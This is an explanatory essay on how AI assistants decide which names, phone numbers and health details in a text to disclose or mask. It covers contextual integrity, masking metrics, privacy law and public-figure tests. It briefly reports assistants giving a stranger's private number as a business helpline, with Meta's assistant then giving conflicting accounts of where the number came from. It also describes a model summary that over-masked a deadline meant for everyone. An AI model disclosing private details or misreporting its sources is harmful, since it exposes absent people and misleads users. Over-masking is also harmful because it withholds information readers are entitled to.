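# Which names an AI assistant may repeat and which it should mask: contextual privacy, public figures and the cost of masking

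## What an assistant decides when a text contains names

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that reads and writes text for a user. People use assistants to summarise email threads, draft replies, write up meetings and answer questions about documents, and this material is full of names, phone numbers and addresses. Some of these belong to ministers, companies and helplines, and others to private people, whose details can look public merely because they appear in a widely shared thread or on an old web page. Whenever an assistant writes for a reader, it also decides which of these details the reader sees. Contextual masking is the task of making this decision well.

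In the simplest case, the assistant has a source text and an instruction that indicates, explicitly or implicitly, who will read the result. For each name or number in the source, the assistant either discloses it to that reader or masks it (hides it in some way). The decision matters more when the assistant is an agent, a language model that acts for a user through tools such as email, search and files, because an agent may send a message before the user has read it.

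### The residents' newsletter

In an invented case, the secretary of a residents' association pastes an email thread into an assistant and asks for a newsletter item about a planned bus lane. In the thread, transport minister Helen Marsh has approved the money, councillor Tom Okafor objects to the route, and a firm, Marlowe Transport, hopes to run the buses. Planning officer Priya Nair announces the hearings and gives the council helpline number. In one message she adds her personal mobile number for a neighbour, Ruth Levin, who keeps missing the hearings because of chemotherapy. The newsletter goes to every household in the area.

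A named entity is a person, organisation, place or similar item that a text refers to by name, and people who work on masking usually also count identifying details such as phone numbers. Counted this way, the thread has seven entities: four people, two phone numbers and a firm. A mention is one occurrence of an entity, so if Levin's name appears six times, that is six mentions of one entity.

Suppose Levin's name and Nair's mobile number should be masked and the other five entities should stay. The reasons come mostly from contextual integrity, the theory that a disclosure should be judged by the norms of the setting the information came from.

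The usual legal and technical category, personally identifiable information (PII), is not enough to decide this. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines PII as information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, alone or in combination with other linked information. All four people's names meet that definition, including the minister's, and so do many details that are not names. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) separates direct identifiers, such as a full name or a mobile number, from quasi-identifiers, which reveal someone only in combination. It cites an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together single out between 63 and 87% of the US population. Whether a detail is PII depends on what it can reveal, but the assistant has to decide whether the newsletter's readers should have it.

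The type of an entity doesn't settle whether to mask it, either. The thread has two phone numbers, one to print and one to hide. Lee (2026), in *ReCoPII*, built a collection of synthetic Korean documents around pairs like this. In one customer-service record, the customer's email address should be masked but the department's address for inquiries should stay, although both look like ordinary personal addresses. In a recommendation letter, the candidate's name should be masked, but the name of John Kindervag, who proposed the security model that the candidate used, can remain. Across the collection, 1,035 landline numbers are labelled "mask" and 1,851 "keep". Lee added most of the keepable items deliberately, so the proportions are weak evidence about real correspondence, but pairs like these are familiar. Software that only looks for names and numbers will therefore flag too much. *GAMA*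 (2025), a proposal for anonymising the tasks that people send to language models, acknowledges that whether an entity is private depends on context and common sense.

### Four ways to mask

When the assistant hides something, it has to put something else in its place. Here is one sentence from the thread, with Levin's name and the mobile number masked in four ways.

| Way of masking | Result |
|---|---|
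| None (original) | Ruth Levin rang Priya Nair on 07700 900142 to ask for a later hearing. |
| Blank | █████ rang Priya Nair on █████ to ask for a later hearing. |
| Typed placeholder | PERSON rang Priya Nair on PHONE NUMBER to ask for a later hearing. |
| Consistent pseudonym | Anna Cole rang Priya Nair on 07700 900385 to ask for a later hearing. |
| Generalisation | A resident rang Priya Nair on her mobile to ask for a later hearing. |

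Replacing a name with a blank reveals the least but also removes the most meaning. Mozes and Kleinberg (2021), in *No Intruder, no Validity*, accept this method for documents that a government releases without expecting further analysis, but warn that it can leave a text useless to anyone who wants to study it. An assistant writing new text can also omit the whole sentence, in which case readers have no sign that anything is missing.

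A typed placeholder shows what kind of information it replaced. A consistent pseudonym also lets a reader follow one person through a long text, because the same false name replaces the real one each time. Both can also be used temporarily. *CAMP* (2026) describes a filter that sits between a user and a chatbot run by an outside company. The filter replaces real names, institutions and places with invented ones before sending the message, then restores the originals in the reply, so the user sees the real names but the outside model never receives them. It discards its list of swaps when the session ends. For bank account and card numbers, it makes no swap and sends only a placeholder marked as blocked, on the principle that no context justifies passing them on.

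That arrangement works because no human reads the false names. A pseudonym would be a poor choice in a newsletter because residents would wonder who Anna Cole is. An invented phone number may also belong to a real person.

Generalisation replaces the entity with a vaguer description that is still true. It reads naturally, and for Levin it is probably what a careful human secretary would write. It is hard to choose how vague to be. "A resident" hides Levin well, but "a resident who is having chemotherapy" may not, at least on a short street. Placeholders and generalisations are also not always distinct in practice. Mozes and Kleinberg mention a system that can replace London with either LOCATION or ENGLISH_CITY, and the second tells the reader a good deal more.

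### Counting the errors

An assistant can disclose too much or mask too much. Leakage is the share of entities needing a mask that the assistant discloses, and over-masking is the share of entities it could disclose that it masks. Much of the literature uses recall and precision, an older pair of measures from information retrieval. Recall is the share of entities needing a mask that the assistant masks, so it equals one minus leakage. Precision is the share of masked entities that needed a mask.

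Two crude rules illustrate how the measures work on the newsletter. The cautious rule masks every person's name and every phone number. The fame rule masks only the names of people who are not famous, and it does not mask phone numbers. We assume that only the minister counts as famous among the four people in the thread.

| Entity | Assumed right answer | Cautious rule | Fame rule |
|---|---|---|---|
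| Helen Marsh, minister | keep | mask | keep |
| Tom Okafor, councillor | keep | mask | mask |
| Ruth Levin, neighbour | mask | mask | mask |
| Priya Nair, planning officer | keep | mask | mask |
| Nair's personal mobile | mask | mask | keep |
| Council helpline | keep | mask | keep |
| Marlowe Transport | keep | keep | keep |
| **Leakage** | | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| **Over-masking** | | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
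| **Precision** | | 2/6 | 1/3 |
| **Recall** | | 2/2 | 1/2 |

The cautious rule leaks nothing, but it leaves the bus company as the only name in the item. The fame rule has an odder result, because it hides Nair's name but leaves her private number in the text.

The two rules tie on precision, at one third, although the cautious rule over-masks twice as many entities. Precision divides by the number of items a rule masks, so it depends on the mix of entities in the text as well as the quality of the decisions. When a text has few items to keep, even a rule that masks indiscriminately can score well. Lee's main test contains 11,045 mentions to mask and 1,750 to keep. A program that masked every mention would score 86% on precision while wrongly masking all 1,750 that should be kept. Leakage and over-masking are safer measures to rely on because each is calculated over a fixed group of entities.

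Real systems tend towards the cautious rule. In *CyberMaskQA* (2026), a test built on computer security questions, Ministral-3-8B had the highest recall, at 92.5%, but its precision was only 61.7%, so nearly four in ten of its masks were unnecessary. With incident numbers, ticket numbers and equipment codes, the models tended to mask anything that resembled an identifier.

The cautious rule's perfect record on leakage also depends on the software finding every name and number. Lee tried the same policy with trained detectors, masking whatever they found, and compared the results with human annotators' judgments. The three detectors that Lee reports in most detail masked over 99% of the mentions that the annotators would have kept, but still leaked between 17 and 20% of those that needed hiding, because they missed them wholly or in part.

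A score also depends on what one counts. If the assistant masks five of the six mentions of Levin, it has leaked only one, but every household still learns her name. Pilán and colleagues therefore treat an identifier as hidden only if every occurrence in the document is masked. They also give a full name more weight than a nationality or a gender, since disclosing it does more harm. Masking nearly every identifying detail can still leave a person recognizable. In an example from Mozes and Kleinberg, a passage hides a politician's name, country, office and dates but leaves in the nickname "Iron Lady", so most readers will still think of Margaret Thatcher.

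### Who pays for each error

Leakage first harms the person the information is about, who is usually absent from the conversation and may not learn of it until strangers get in touch. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a 39-year-old Spanish engineer whose number Google's Gemini gave out as that of an online pharmacy. Between August and October he received at least eight calls or messages. One person wanted a second-hand mountain bike, another asked where to bring a car for cleaning, and a Russian cook looking for work had got the number from ChatGPT. The engineer withheld his surname from the newspaper to keep the trouble from affecting his job.

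A wrong number in an assistant's answer can expose the people who rely on it as well as the person who owns it. One woman, who thought she was writing to a clinic, sent the man who owned the number a long message about an intimate medical treatment, with her name and photograph attached.

Such cases recur. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records that Meta's assistant gave a private individual's number to a user who had asked for a train company's contact details. Gizmodo (2026), drawing on reporting by Eileen Guo at MIT Technology Review, mentions a software developer in Israel who began to get customer-service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Both cases differ somewhat from the newsletter problem, because the chatbots were answering strangers and attached a private number to the wrong business, whereas the secretary's assistant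 would be copying a correct number from a thread in front of it. The result for the phone's owner is much the same. Nair can change her number, but Levin is worse off because she cannot make her neighbours forget that she is ill.

Over-masking harms the reader and the user who asked for the text. Under the cautious rule, residents would learn that an unnamed politician had approved a bus lane and that another had objected, but they would not know which councillor to write to and could not ring the helpline. Masking also hurts Okafor, since a councillor who opposes a route presumably wants voters to know. *1-2-3 Check* (2025), a study of language models that check one another's work for private information, contains an extreme example. The models had to summarise a meeting in which one fact was confidential and the deadline, August 15th, was meant for everyone. The finished summary left out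 both, and readers could learn little more from it than that a meeting about the project had taken place.

Over-masking is often easier to repair than leakage, because a user who sees a row of blanks can ask for the names back. But the user has to notice that something is missing. The meeting summary had no blanks, so someone who had missed the meeting would have had no reason to suspect that a deadline existed. Leakage is close to permanent once the newsletter has gone out. These differences don't give a general rule for weighing the two errors. Printing Levin's name next to her diagnosis is plainly worse than hiding the name of a bus company, but it is much less clear how many missing helpline numbers would be as bad as one leaked mobile number.

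All of these scores depend on a set of right answers, which for the newsletter are only assumptions. Nair is a planning officer doing public work, which is an argument for naming her, but a junior official in a heated local dispute might reasonably ask to appear by job title alone. Levin may have told the whole street about her treatment and may want the hearings moved because of it. Even people following the same instructions do not always agree. Four annotators who judged samples from Lee's documents without seeing the labels agreed with 96% of the decisions to mask and 88% of the decisions to keep. They were members of the project and followed a fixed policy, so residents of a real street would probably agree less.

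## Contextual integrity and information that is already published

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out contextual integrity in a 2004 law-review article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, and expanded it in a 2009 book, *Privacy in Context*. The theory starts from the observation that people routinely share personal information, such as their symptoms with doctors and their incomes with the tax office, without feeling wronged. They object when the information turns up somewhere it doesn't belong.

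Nissenbaum took part of the idea from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that each sphere of social life distributes its goods by its own rules. Money may properly buy a car, for example, but not an acquittal. On this view, information also follows the rules of its setting, so a diagnosis that passes between a patient and a nurse would be out of place in an employer's files. The 2004 article addressed public surveillance, which older theories had trouble faulting because it records only what people do in the open.

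### Five parameters and an entrenched norm

In this theory, a context is a social sphere such as health care, education or local government. In *Position*, a critique of how language-model researchers use the theory, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) stress that a context is more than the task at hand. Each context has roles (patient, teacher, councillor), usual activities, norms and the values that those norms serve.

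Five parameters describe any information flow: the data subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. When a patient tells a doctor about chest pain in confidence, the patient is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, the type is medical and the principle is confidentiality. A norm has to specify the same five parameters. If it leaves any out, as "medical data is private" does, it can't be used to decide definitively whether a particular flow is acceptable.

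The baseline is the entrenched norm, meaning what people in that context already expect. A flow that breaks this norm is a violation at first sight, but not necessarily wrong. Mussgnug (2024), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, describes this as a measured conservatism in which a breach should cause alarm and then scrutiny, because settled norms often reflect accumulated experience. By the book's test, a new practice may replace an old norm if it better serves the values and purposes of the context.

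Shvartzshnaider and Duddu describe the scrutiny as three levels of questions. Suppose the residents' association starts printing a list of everyone who spoke at each hearing and which side they took, which until now only the people in the hall knew.

- **Interests.** Residents who could not attend gain from the list, and speakers who fear a neighbour's resentment lose.
- **Political and moral values.** The list makes local decisions more open, but it may be unfair to people who spoke without expecting to appear in print.
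- **The purposes of the context.** A planning hearing exists to collect honest objections before a decision. If the list keeps people away, it damages the thing it was meant to publicise.

A list limited to councillors and firms would probably pass at all three levels. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu take a real example from Nissenbaum, in which US physicians must report certain diseases to the authorities. Some patients may regard this as a breach of confidence, but it serves public health.

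### How this differs from secrecy and control

Two older ideas of privacy give different answers about the newsletter. Shmatikov quotes both in the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. Charles Fried defines privacy as the control we have over information about ourselves, while Ruth Gavison defines it as a limit on other people's access to a person, which is close to the everyday idea of secrecy.

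If privacy means secrecy, Levin has already lost most of hers, because several people on the thread know about the chemotherapy and the newsletter only adds more. By that definition, Levin also loses privacy when she tells a doctor, which is odd, since nobody minds that flow of information.

If privacy is control, what matters is whether each person agreed. That protects Levin, but it also lets Councillor Okafor veto any report that he opposed the route. Control is also hard to exercise in practice, because people often can't foresee how their information will be used. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that clearer wording cannot fix consent notices, because they assume people can understand everything relevant to the choice when they agree. Levin, writing to the thread, could not have foreseen that someone would later feed it to an assistant.

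Under contextual integrity, consent is one of several transmission principles, and reaching fewer readers does not in itself make a disclosure better. Okafor's objection may go to every household because voters need it. Nissenbaum (2007) offers the theory as a framework for judging the transfer of personal information, not as a full definition of privacy.

### Levin and Nair, one parameter at a time

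To fill in the parameters, one more fact about the invented thread is necessary. Assume that Levin explained the missed hearings there herself.

| Parameter | Levin's illness, in the thread | Levin's illness, in the newsletter | Nair's mobile, in the thread | Nair's mobile, in the newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Levin, a resident | same | Nair, a planning officer | same |
| Sender | Levin | the association | Nair | the association |
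| Recipient | people concerned with the hearings | every household | Levin, in view of the thread | every household |
| Information type | a named person's treatment | same | a personal number | same |
| Transmission principle | told to explain an absence | general publication | given to help one resident | general publication |

The thread and the newsletter share the same subject and type of information and differ only in the other three parameters, so a filter that checks only subject and type cannot tell the thread from the newsletter.

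*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) says that changing any one of the five parameters could change what people expect, and applies this point to text that companies use for training. Some changes make no difference, however. The next table starts from the newsletter version, where the verdict is "mask", and changes one parameter at a time.

| Parameter changed | Levin's illness | Nair's mobile |
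|---|---|---|
| Data subject | the patient is the minister, who must hand over the decision: arguable | the number is another resident's: still mask |
| Sender | the council prints the item instead: still mask | the council prints the item instead: still mask |
| Recipient | only the clerk who schedules hearings: keep | only Levin: keep |
| Information type | only a request for later hearings, with no illness: arguable | Nair's office number: keep |
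| Transmission principle | Levin asks for the story to appear: keep | Nair offers the number to all residents: keep |

The judgments in both columns depend mostly on the recipient and the transmission principle. The minister's case is arguable because an illness that affects a public decision may be the public's business, though tests for who counts as a public figure differ. Levin's request for later hearings is also arguable, because a resident who speaks up about a public hearing has taken a small part in public life, but perhaps not one that warrants printing the resident's name.

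People can also consent only for themselves. If Levin writes an item thanking Nair and includes Nair's mobile number, Levin's consent does not cover Nair. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) adds slots for secondary subjects to the usual five parameters because group photos, contact lists and shared messages often concern several people.

### The argument from prior publication

Now suppose the council posts the whole thread on its website among the papers for the hearing. The secretary could reason that the details are out anyway, so the newsletter may as well include them. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

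1. The information is open to anyone.
2. No privacy norm applies to information that is open to anyone.
3. Repeating it gives readers nothing they could not already get.
4. A repetition that gives readers nothing new harms no one.

From these it follows that an assistant may repeat whatever is already public.

The first premise is literally true of the council's website, but a page may be open to anyone by mistake, for a limited period, or in a place that almost nobody visits. Gizmodo reports that the phone book once brought the numbers and addresses of most people in an American city to every home. People thought this was normal, though many now treat the same details as intimate. The phone book had a known audience and purpose, and subscribers could generally ask to be left out, whereas a planning officer whose mobile number appears on page nine of a scanned attachment made no comparable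 choice.

Nissenbaum has attacked the second premise longest. Nissenbaum (1998) defends "privacy in public", an idea introduced in an article the year before, and rejects the assumption that there is a class of public information to which no privacy norms apply. In an example from the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman, a woman marches openly for gay rights in San Francisco but keeps her sexuality from family and colleagues in Sacramento. The streets are public, and so are the newspapers that might photograph the march, but someone who tells her employer still moves the information into a setting with different norms. Levin's position is similar, because hearing papers are there to help people follow a planning decision, and a neighbour who learns of the illness from the newsletter has no such purpose.

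The third premise fails in two ways. The first concerns the effort needed to find a fact. A fact that takes an afternoon in an archive to find is, in practice, available only to people with a reason to look, and an assistant that answers in seconds removes that effort for everyone. In 1989 the US Supreme Court relied on the difference between scattered and compiled records when it refused a freedom-of-information request for a person's criminal record. Much of the record was scattered through public files, but the Court held that a single computerised summary raised a separate privacy interest.

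The other failure is aggregation, the combining of facts that are harmless separately. Suppose one web page gives Levin's street, a fundraising page gives the dates of hospital treatment, and an old club newsletter mentions that Levin lives alone. A burglar could learn from an answer combining these facts when the house will be empty, which no single source reveals. In a 1998 article, Nissenbaum rejects the assumption that a collection cannot violate privacy if none of its parts does.

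**The fourth premise** grants that readers learn nothing new, but harm can come from attention as well as knowledge. Strangers kept contacting the Spanish engineer in Pérez Colomé's article, and learning that the number was already on some web page would have been no comfort. An assistant does the same kind of damage if it mentions an old conviction, reported once in a local paper, whenever someone asks about the person. Under contextual integrity, a flow can also be wrong without causing measurable harm, for instance if it breaks a confidence and the subject never finds out.

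There is a good case for letting an assistant repeat names that are already lawfully public. Free expression would mean little if people could not repeat lawful public statements. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not penalise a broadcaster for accurately reporting a rape victim's name taken from court records open to the public, though few people would call that disclosure kind. The Court worried that the press would censor itself if it was unsure which public records it could safely use. An assistant with a strict masking rule would similarly withhold public information, on a much larger scale.

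Accountability is another reason to repeat published names, and combining public facts about people can serve it. A reporter might match a register of company directors against a list of council contracts to expose a conflict of interest. If Okafor turned out to own shares in a rival bus company, the newsletter should be able to report it using public filings. Masking a name that any reader can find in one search also gives the person little protection and wastes the reader's time.

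All of this fits contextual integrity fairly well, because registers and court files exist partly so that outsiders can check on people in power. Prior publication is strong evidence that sharing information again is acceptable when the new audience and purpose resemble the old ones. It is weak evidence that Levin's illness may be repeated, since the illness appears in the hearing papers only because nobody removed it.

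### What European and Californian law say

The second premise largely fails under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data whether or not they are already public. An organisation that copies a name from a website still needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override, and it must normally tell the person where it got the data. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Finnish company that had republished income data from public tax records. It held, under the GDPR's predecessor, that a general exemption for published information would largely deprive the law of its effect. The GDPR does lift one restriction, its special ban on handling health data and other sensitive categories, for data that the person has "manifestly made public". That would include Levin's own public post about the chemotherapy,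 but not the council's upload of the thread.

In 2003 the same court ruled on a case similar to the newsletter. A Swedish church volunteer had written on a home page that a colleague had injured a foot and was working half-time. The court treated this as health data, and held that the exemption for purely personal activities does not cover publication to an unlimited audience on the internet. European law also requires countries to reconcile data protection with free expression, so journalists have more freedom to publish than this ruling suggests.

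The California Consumer Privacy Act largely accepts the premise. Its definition of personal information excludes "publicly available" information, which includes government records and anything a business reasonably believes that the consumer or widely distributed media lawfully made public. That category also covers information passed on by someone the consumer told, if the consumer had not restricted it to a specific audience, so a remark in a forwarded email might qualify. The Act binds only businesses of a certain size or kind, so it would not apply to a residents' association.

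An assistant that copied Levin's details from the council's website could therefore face quite different laws in Dublin and in Los Angeles, though the neighbours' expectations would probably differ much less.

### The WhatsApp number

In June 2025, Meta's WhatsApp assistant presented a private phone number as a train company's. The case tests the argument because the number really was online. The Guardian reported at the time that the user was waiting for a late TransPennine Express train in northern England and that the number belonged to a stranger in Oxfordshire. The assistant later contradicted itself about the number's source, saying in one answer that it came from a database and in another that the digits were generated to fit the format of a UK mobile number. The OECD logged the case as an incident because it judged that harm had already occurred.

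Meta replied that a quick online search would find the number, and that it had the same first five digits as the train company's customer-service number. Meta also said that it does not train the assistant on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp or on their private conversations.

Even if we grant Meta's first premise, the two flows have different parameters. On the web, the owner or someone acting for the owner had made the number available to people who wanted to reach the owner. In the chat, the sender was an assistant, the recipient was a passenger with a complaint about a train, and the principle was "here is the helpline you asked for". The number's publication may explain how the assistant got it, but it doesn't make this flow appropriate. The third premise also fails, because the answer did give the passenger something new, a false reason to call.

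Meta's remark about the first five digits suggests a different explanation, which is harder to fit into contextual integrity. A UK mobile number has eleven digits, so fixing five of them leaves a million possibilities, many of them in use. The model may have produced a plausible string that happened to be a real person's number. In that case no information about the owner passed from the website to the passenger, and there was no earlier context whose norms could be violated. The owner faces the same calls either way. Contextual integrity explains well why it is wrong to repeat a real number for the wrong purpose, but an invented number that turns out to be real is perhaps better treated as an accuracy error that also harms privacy. Checking whether the number belonged to the train company would have caught the error whether the number was copied or invented.

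### Unjust norms, missing norms and mixed contexts

Few people seem to oppose the theory outright. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* reports finding no dissenters among the scientists who discuss it. The theory nevertheless has several serious difficulties.

One objection to contextual integrity is that an entrenched norm can be unjust. If people in a village habitually don't discuss which landowners the council favours, starting from existing expectations initially protects those landowners. Nissenbaum accepts that norms may reflect the victory of some interests over others, and her three levels of scrutiny are partly meant to catch this. That works in theory, but in practice it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to discuss the subject. An assistant that has to answer in seconds is unlikely to carry out a political analysis first, so it will usually follow the existing norm or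 its developers' written instructions.

AI may also create information flows for which no norm exists yet, though Mussgnug thinks people claim this too quickly. Companies have offered chatbots as something like therapy while sharing what users typed with advertisers, which violates existing norms of therapy. There is also an existing norm for phone numbers. Directory enquiries operators gave out listed numbers and withheld those of subscribers who had asked not to appear. An assistant asked for a stranger's mobile number could follow the same norm. The norm is less helpful when the assistant can also compile a profile of the stranger from forty web pages, a service operators didn't offer.

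Even where a norm clearly exists, the theory does not supply its content. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, point out that US health-privacy law limits who may see a clinical record but does not necessarily specify which nurse in a clinic may open a particular patient's file. When they asked language models to label 105 invented documents, mostly from a clinic, the models put 78 to 86% of them in the right sensitivity category, but the worst performer matched the list of roles allowed to see a document only 23% of the time. The researchers had written the correct lists themselves, so some of the mismatch may reflect choices that another clinic would make differently. This supports their point that a document's contents reveal much more about the type of information in it than about who should receive it. They conclude that an accountable person or body should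 write the policy and that software outside the model should enforce it.

Contexts also mix within a single conversation. The residents' thread is about local government, but Levin's message brings in health, and Nair's offer of a mobile number is a private kindness. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, see this as a general problem with chatbots that handle every kind of task. Older software did one job, so its designers could at least choose privacy rules to suit it. Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on protecting what users type into a language model, and over three quarters proposed methods meant for every kind of use. All 11 publicly available tools they found were also meant for every kind of use.

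Ganesh and colleagues' main remedy is to separate uses with very different privacy needs, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do with dedicated health products. This makes sense for someone who wants medical advice, but it would not help the secretary, because the health information is part of a planning thread and would be included in any planning product that handled it. They also doubt that one tool can be both easy to use and adaptable to every domain, since users would have to understand the norms themselves to adapt it.

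Finally, the text may not contain the facts needed to decide. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* argues that people use information from outside a conversation to judge what to pass on, so no observer, human or computer, could reach the same judgment from the words alone. Models have improved greatly since 2022, but even a better model cannot tell from the thread whether Levin has told the whole street, though it can ask the secretary, who may know.

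### Has AI research applied the theory properly?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that language-model research has mostly borrowed the vocabulary of contextual integrity. They checked nine works, including several benchmarks of chatbots and agents, against four tenets of the theory.

| Tenet | Works that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Privacy is the appropriate flow of information | 1 of 9 |
| Appropriate flows conform to privacy norms | 0 of 9 |
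| Five parameters define a flow | 7 of 9 |
| A further ethical test decides whether norms are legitimate | 0 of 9 |

Most of the researchers filled in the five slots and then judged the result by something other than a norm. Some checked whether the model had revealed names and places, or anything not needed for the task. Others used statutes. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that the law and the norm can differ. For example, photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Surveys were also common, but a majority preference is not necessarily a norm either, as the disease-reporting case shows.

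They also criticise the experiments because none of the nine works accounted for how a model's verdict may change when someone rewords the question or reorders the possible answers. If a model tends to pick the first option and "appropriate" comes first, it will approve flows regardless of privacy.

The last criticism is the easiest to accept, and researchers can address it by averaging over several wordings and orders. The complaint about norms is harder to act on. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that experts, officials and companies might deliberate until they agree on norms, which could work for hospital records but hardly for each newsletter. A researcher who needs an answer key this year has to use some substitute for agreed norms, and others can at least inspect and dispute statutes and surveys. Ganesh and colleagues share most of the criticism but still accept that an imperfect general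 framework can be a useful baseline, provided its makers state its limits.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that researchers may use parts of the theory, for instance to check legal compliance or study preferences, if they say that is what their results show. They do not call the earlier work obsolete. The same condition applies to masking scores. A leakage rate of 5% against an answer key drawn from a statute measures compliance with the statute. Showing that the people named in the text would agree with the key would take a separate argument.

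## Who counts as a public figure

If Helen Marsh, the minister, were the one having chemotherapy, the newsletter might have a reason to mention it. Most people would say the difference between Marsh and Levin is that Marsh is a public figure. A public figure is a person whose role or prominence gives others a legitimate interest in some facts about them. A private individual has no such role in the matter at hand. Both definitions depend on the facts and the matter in question, so nobody can permanently sort people into two lists.

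Councillor Okafor is a typical mixed case. Residents of his ward need to know how he votes on the bus lane, but people two counties away have never heard of him. He is a public figure when it comes to council business, but much less so when it comes to his marriage. He was a private individual before he stood for election and may become one again. Judges, regulators, encyclopedia editors and researchers have all had to decide who counts as a public figure, though usually for purposes other than masking.

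### Libel and the limited-purpose public figure

The best-known American test comes from the Supreme Court case *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented the family of a young man whom a policeman had shot dead. A magazine that published the views of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, called Gertz a "Leninist" and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. Under earlier rulings, public officials and public figures could win a libel case only by proving "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court had to decide whether Gertz also needed to prove this.

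The Court gave two reasons for treating public figures differently. They usually have better access to the media, so they can answer a false statement, and they have usually accepted closer scrutiny by seeking office or attention. It gave the second reason more weight. It held that a few people have such pervasive fame or influence that they are public figures for all purposes. More commonly, someone joins or is drawn into a particular controversy and becomes a public figure only for the issues it raises. Lawyers call such a person a limited-purpose public figure. The Court thought that people who became public figures through no action of their own must be "exceedingly rare".

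Gertz fell into neither category. He had published several books, served as an officer of civic groups and was well known in some circles, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him. He played little part in the controversy, since he had nothing to do with the policeman's prosecution and never discussed the litigation with the press. A person can therefore be prominent and still count as private in a particular controversy.

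Public curiosity about a person doesn't by itself make them a public figure. In *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat every controversy that interests the public as a public controversy. A magazine had argued that a wealthy couple's divorce was a "cause celebre" and that the wife, Mary Alice Firestone, must therefore be a public figure. The Court regarded her as a private individual, even though she had held press conferences during the divorce.

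These cases are about false statements, and the test determines how much a person must prove to win damages. Masking mostly concerns true details. This makes the argument from media access much weaker, because nobody can rebut a correct phone number. The argument from voluntary exposure applies better, but only to facts that a person taking on the role could expect others to examine. The Court chose broad categories because judging each case individually seemed unworkable, and it admitted that they would treat some different cases alike. Developers of assistants have the same reason to use categories, and theirs will have the same defect.

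### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2025, a Georgia court applied the libel test to a chatbot's output. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary wrongly included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost.

The court held that Walters was "at a minimum" a limited-purpose public figure on gun rights, according to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. He had voluntarily joined that debate and had a large audience through which he could answer false claims. Walters put this audience at 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment, according to law professor Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

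Goldman also reports that the court classed Walters as a limited-purpose public figure for the embezzlement claim. The money supposedly belonged to a gun-rights foundation for which Walters was a media spokesperson, which may be why the court connected the claim to Walters's public role. If so, limited-purpose status can cover more than the subjects a person speaks about in public.

Walters would have lost even as a private individual, because the court also held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had no evidence of negligence, and that he had admitted that he suffered no damage. The ruling therefore does little to support the idea that an assistant may write what it likes about well-known people. It also has no bearing on whether an assistant may give out a radio host's home address.

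### Public debate, public roles and the passage of time

The leading European cases concern privacy itself, so they are closer to masking. In *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012), Princess Caroline of Monaco and her husband complained that German courts had let magazines print a photograph of them on a skiing holiday. The accompanying article described how the family was behaving while her father, the reigning prince, was ill. The German courts allowed this photograph because it illustrated a subject of general interest, but they banned two similar holiday pictures that offered only entertainment. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously accepted this outcome and listed the criteria that matter in such cases:

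- whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest
- how well known the person is, and what the report is about
- how the person has behaved towards the press before
- the content, form and consequences of the publication, including how widely it circulates
- the circumstances in which the photographs were taken

Only one of the five criteria concerns fame. The Court considered the couple public figures whether or not Caroline had official duties, but that status did not entitle the magazines to print two of the three photographs. German courts had previously given only limited protection to anyone they classed as a "figure of contemporary society *par excellence*". They dropped the category after Caroline won an earlier case in 2004, and from then on a publisher had to show why the public had an interest in each photograph.

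Deciding photograph by photograph is much like deciding entity by entity, but the judgment does not settle which entities to mask. The European Court checked only whether the German courts had weighed the interests properly, and it leaves national courts some latitude, so a German court that had banned all three pictures might also have passed review. The idea of a debate of general interest also suits a magazine better than an email. The clerk who schedules planning hearings needs to know that Levin cannot come on Tuesdays, although this contributes to no public debate.

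In *Google Spain SL and Google Inc v Gonzales* (2014), the European Court of Justice considered Google's search results for the name Mario Costeja González, which included newspaper announcements from 16 years earlier about a property auction to recover social security debts. The court held that he could have the links removed from those results unless the Spanish court found a special public interest in keeping them. The newspaper had published the announcements lawfully and could leave them online. The court reasoned that a search on someone's name gives any user a structured overview of that person's life, which can intrude more than the original page. It also held that accurate, lawful information can become irrelevant with time. As a rule, the person's rights outweigh the public's interest in finding the information by name, but a role in public life can reverse the balance.

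Later in 2014, the EU's data protection regulators published 13 criteria for handling such requests. The regulators treat a "role in public life" as a broader idea than "public figure". Public figures have some media exposure, whereas politicians, senior officials, business people and members of regulated professions usually have a role in public life even without it. As a rule of thumb, the regulators consider whether access to the information would protect people against improper public or professional conduct. This test would cover a surgeon's suspension even if the surgeon were little known, but not a famous surgeon's divorce.

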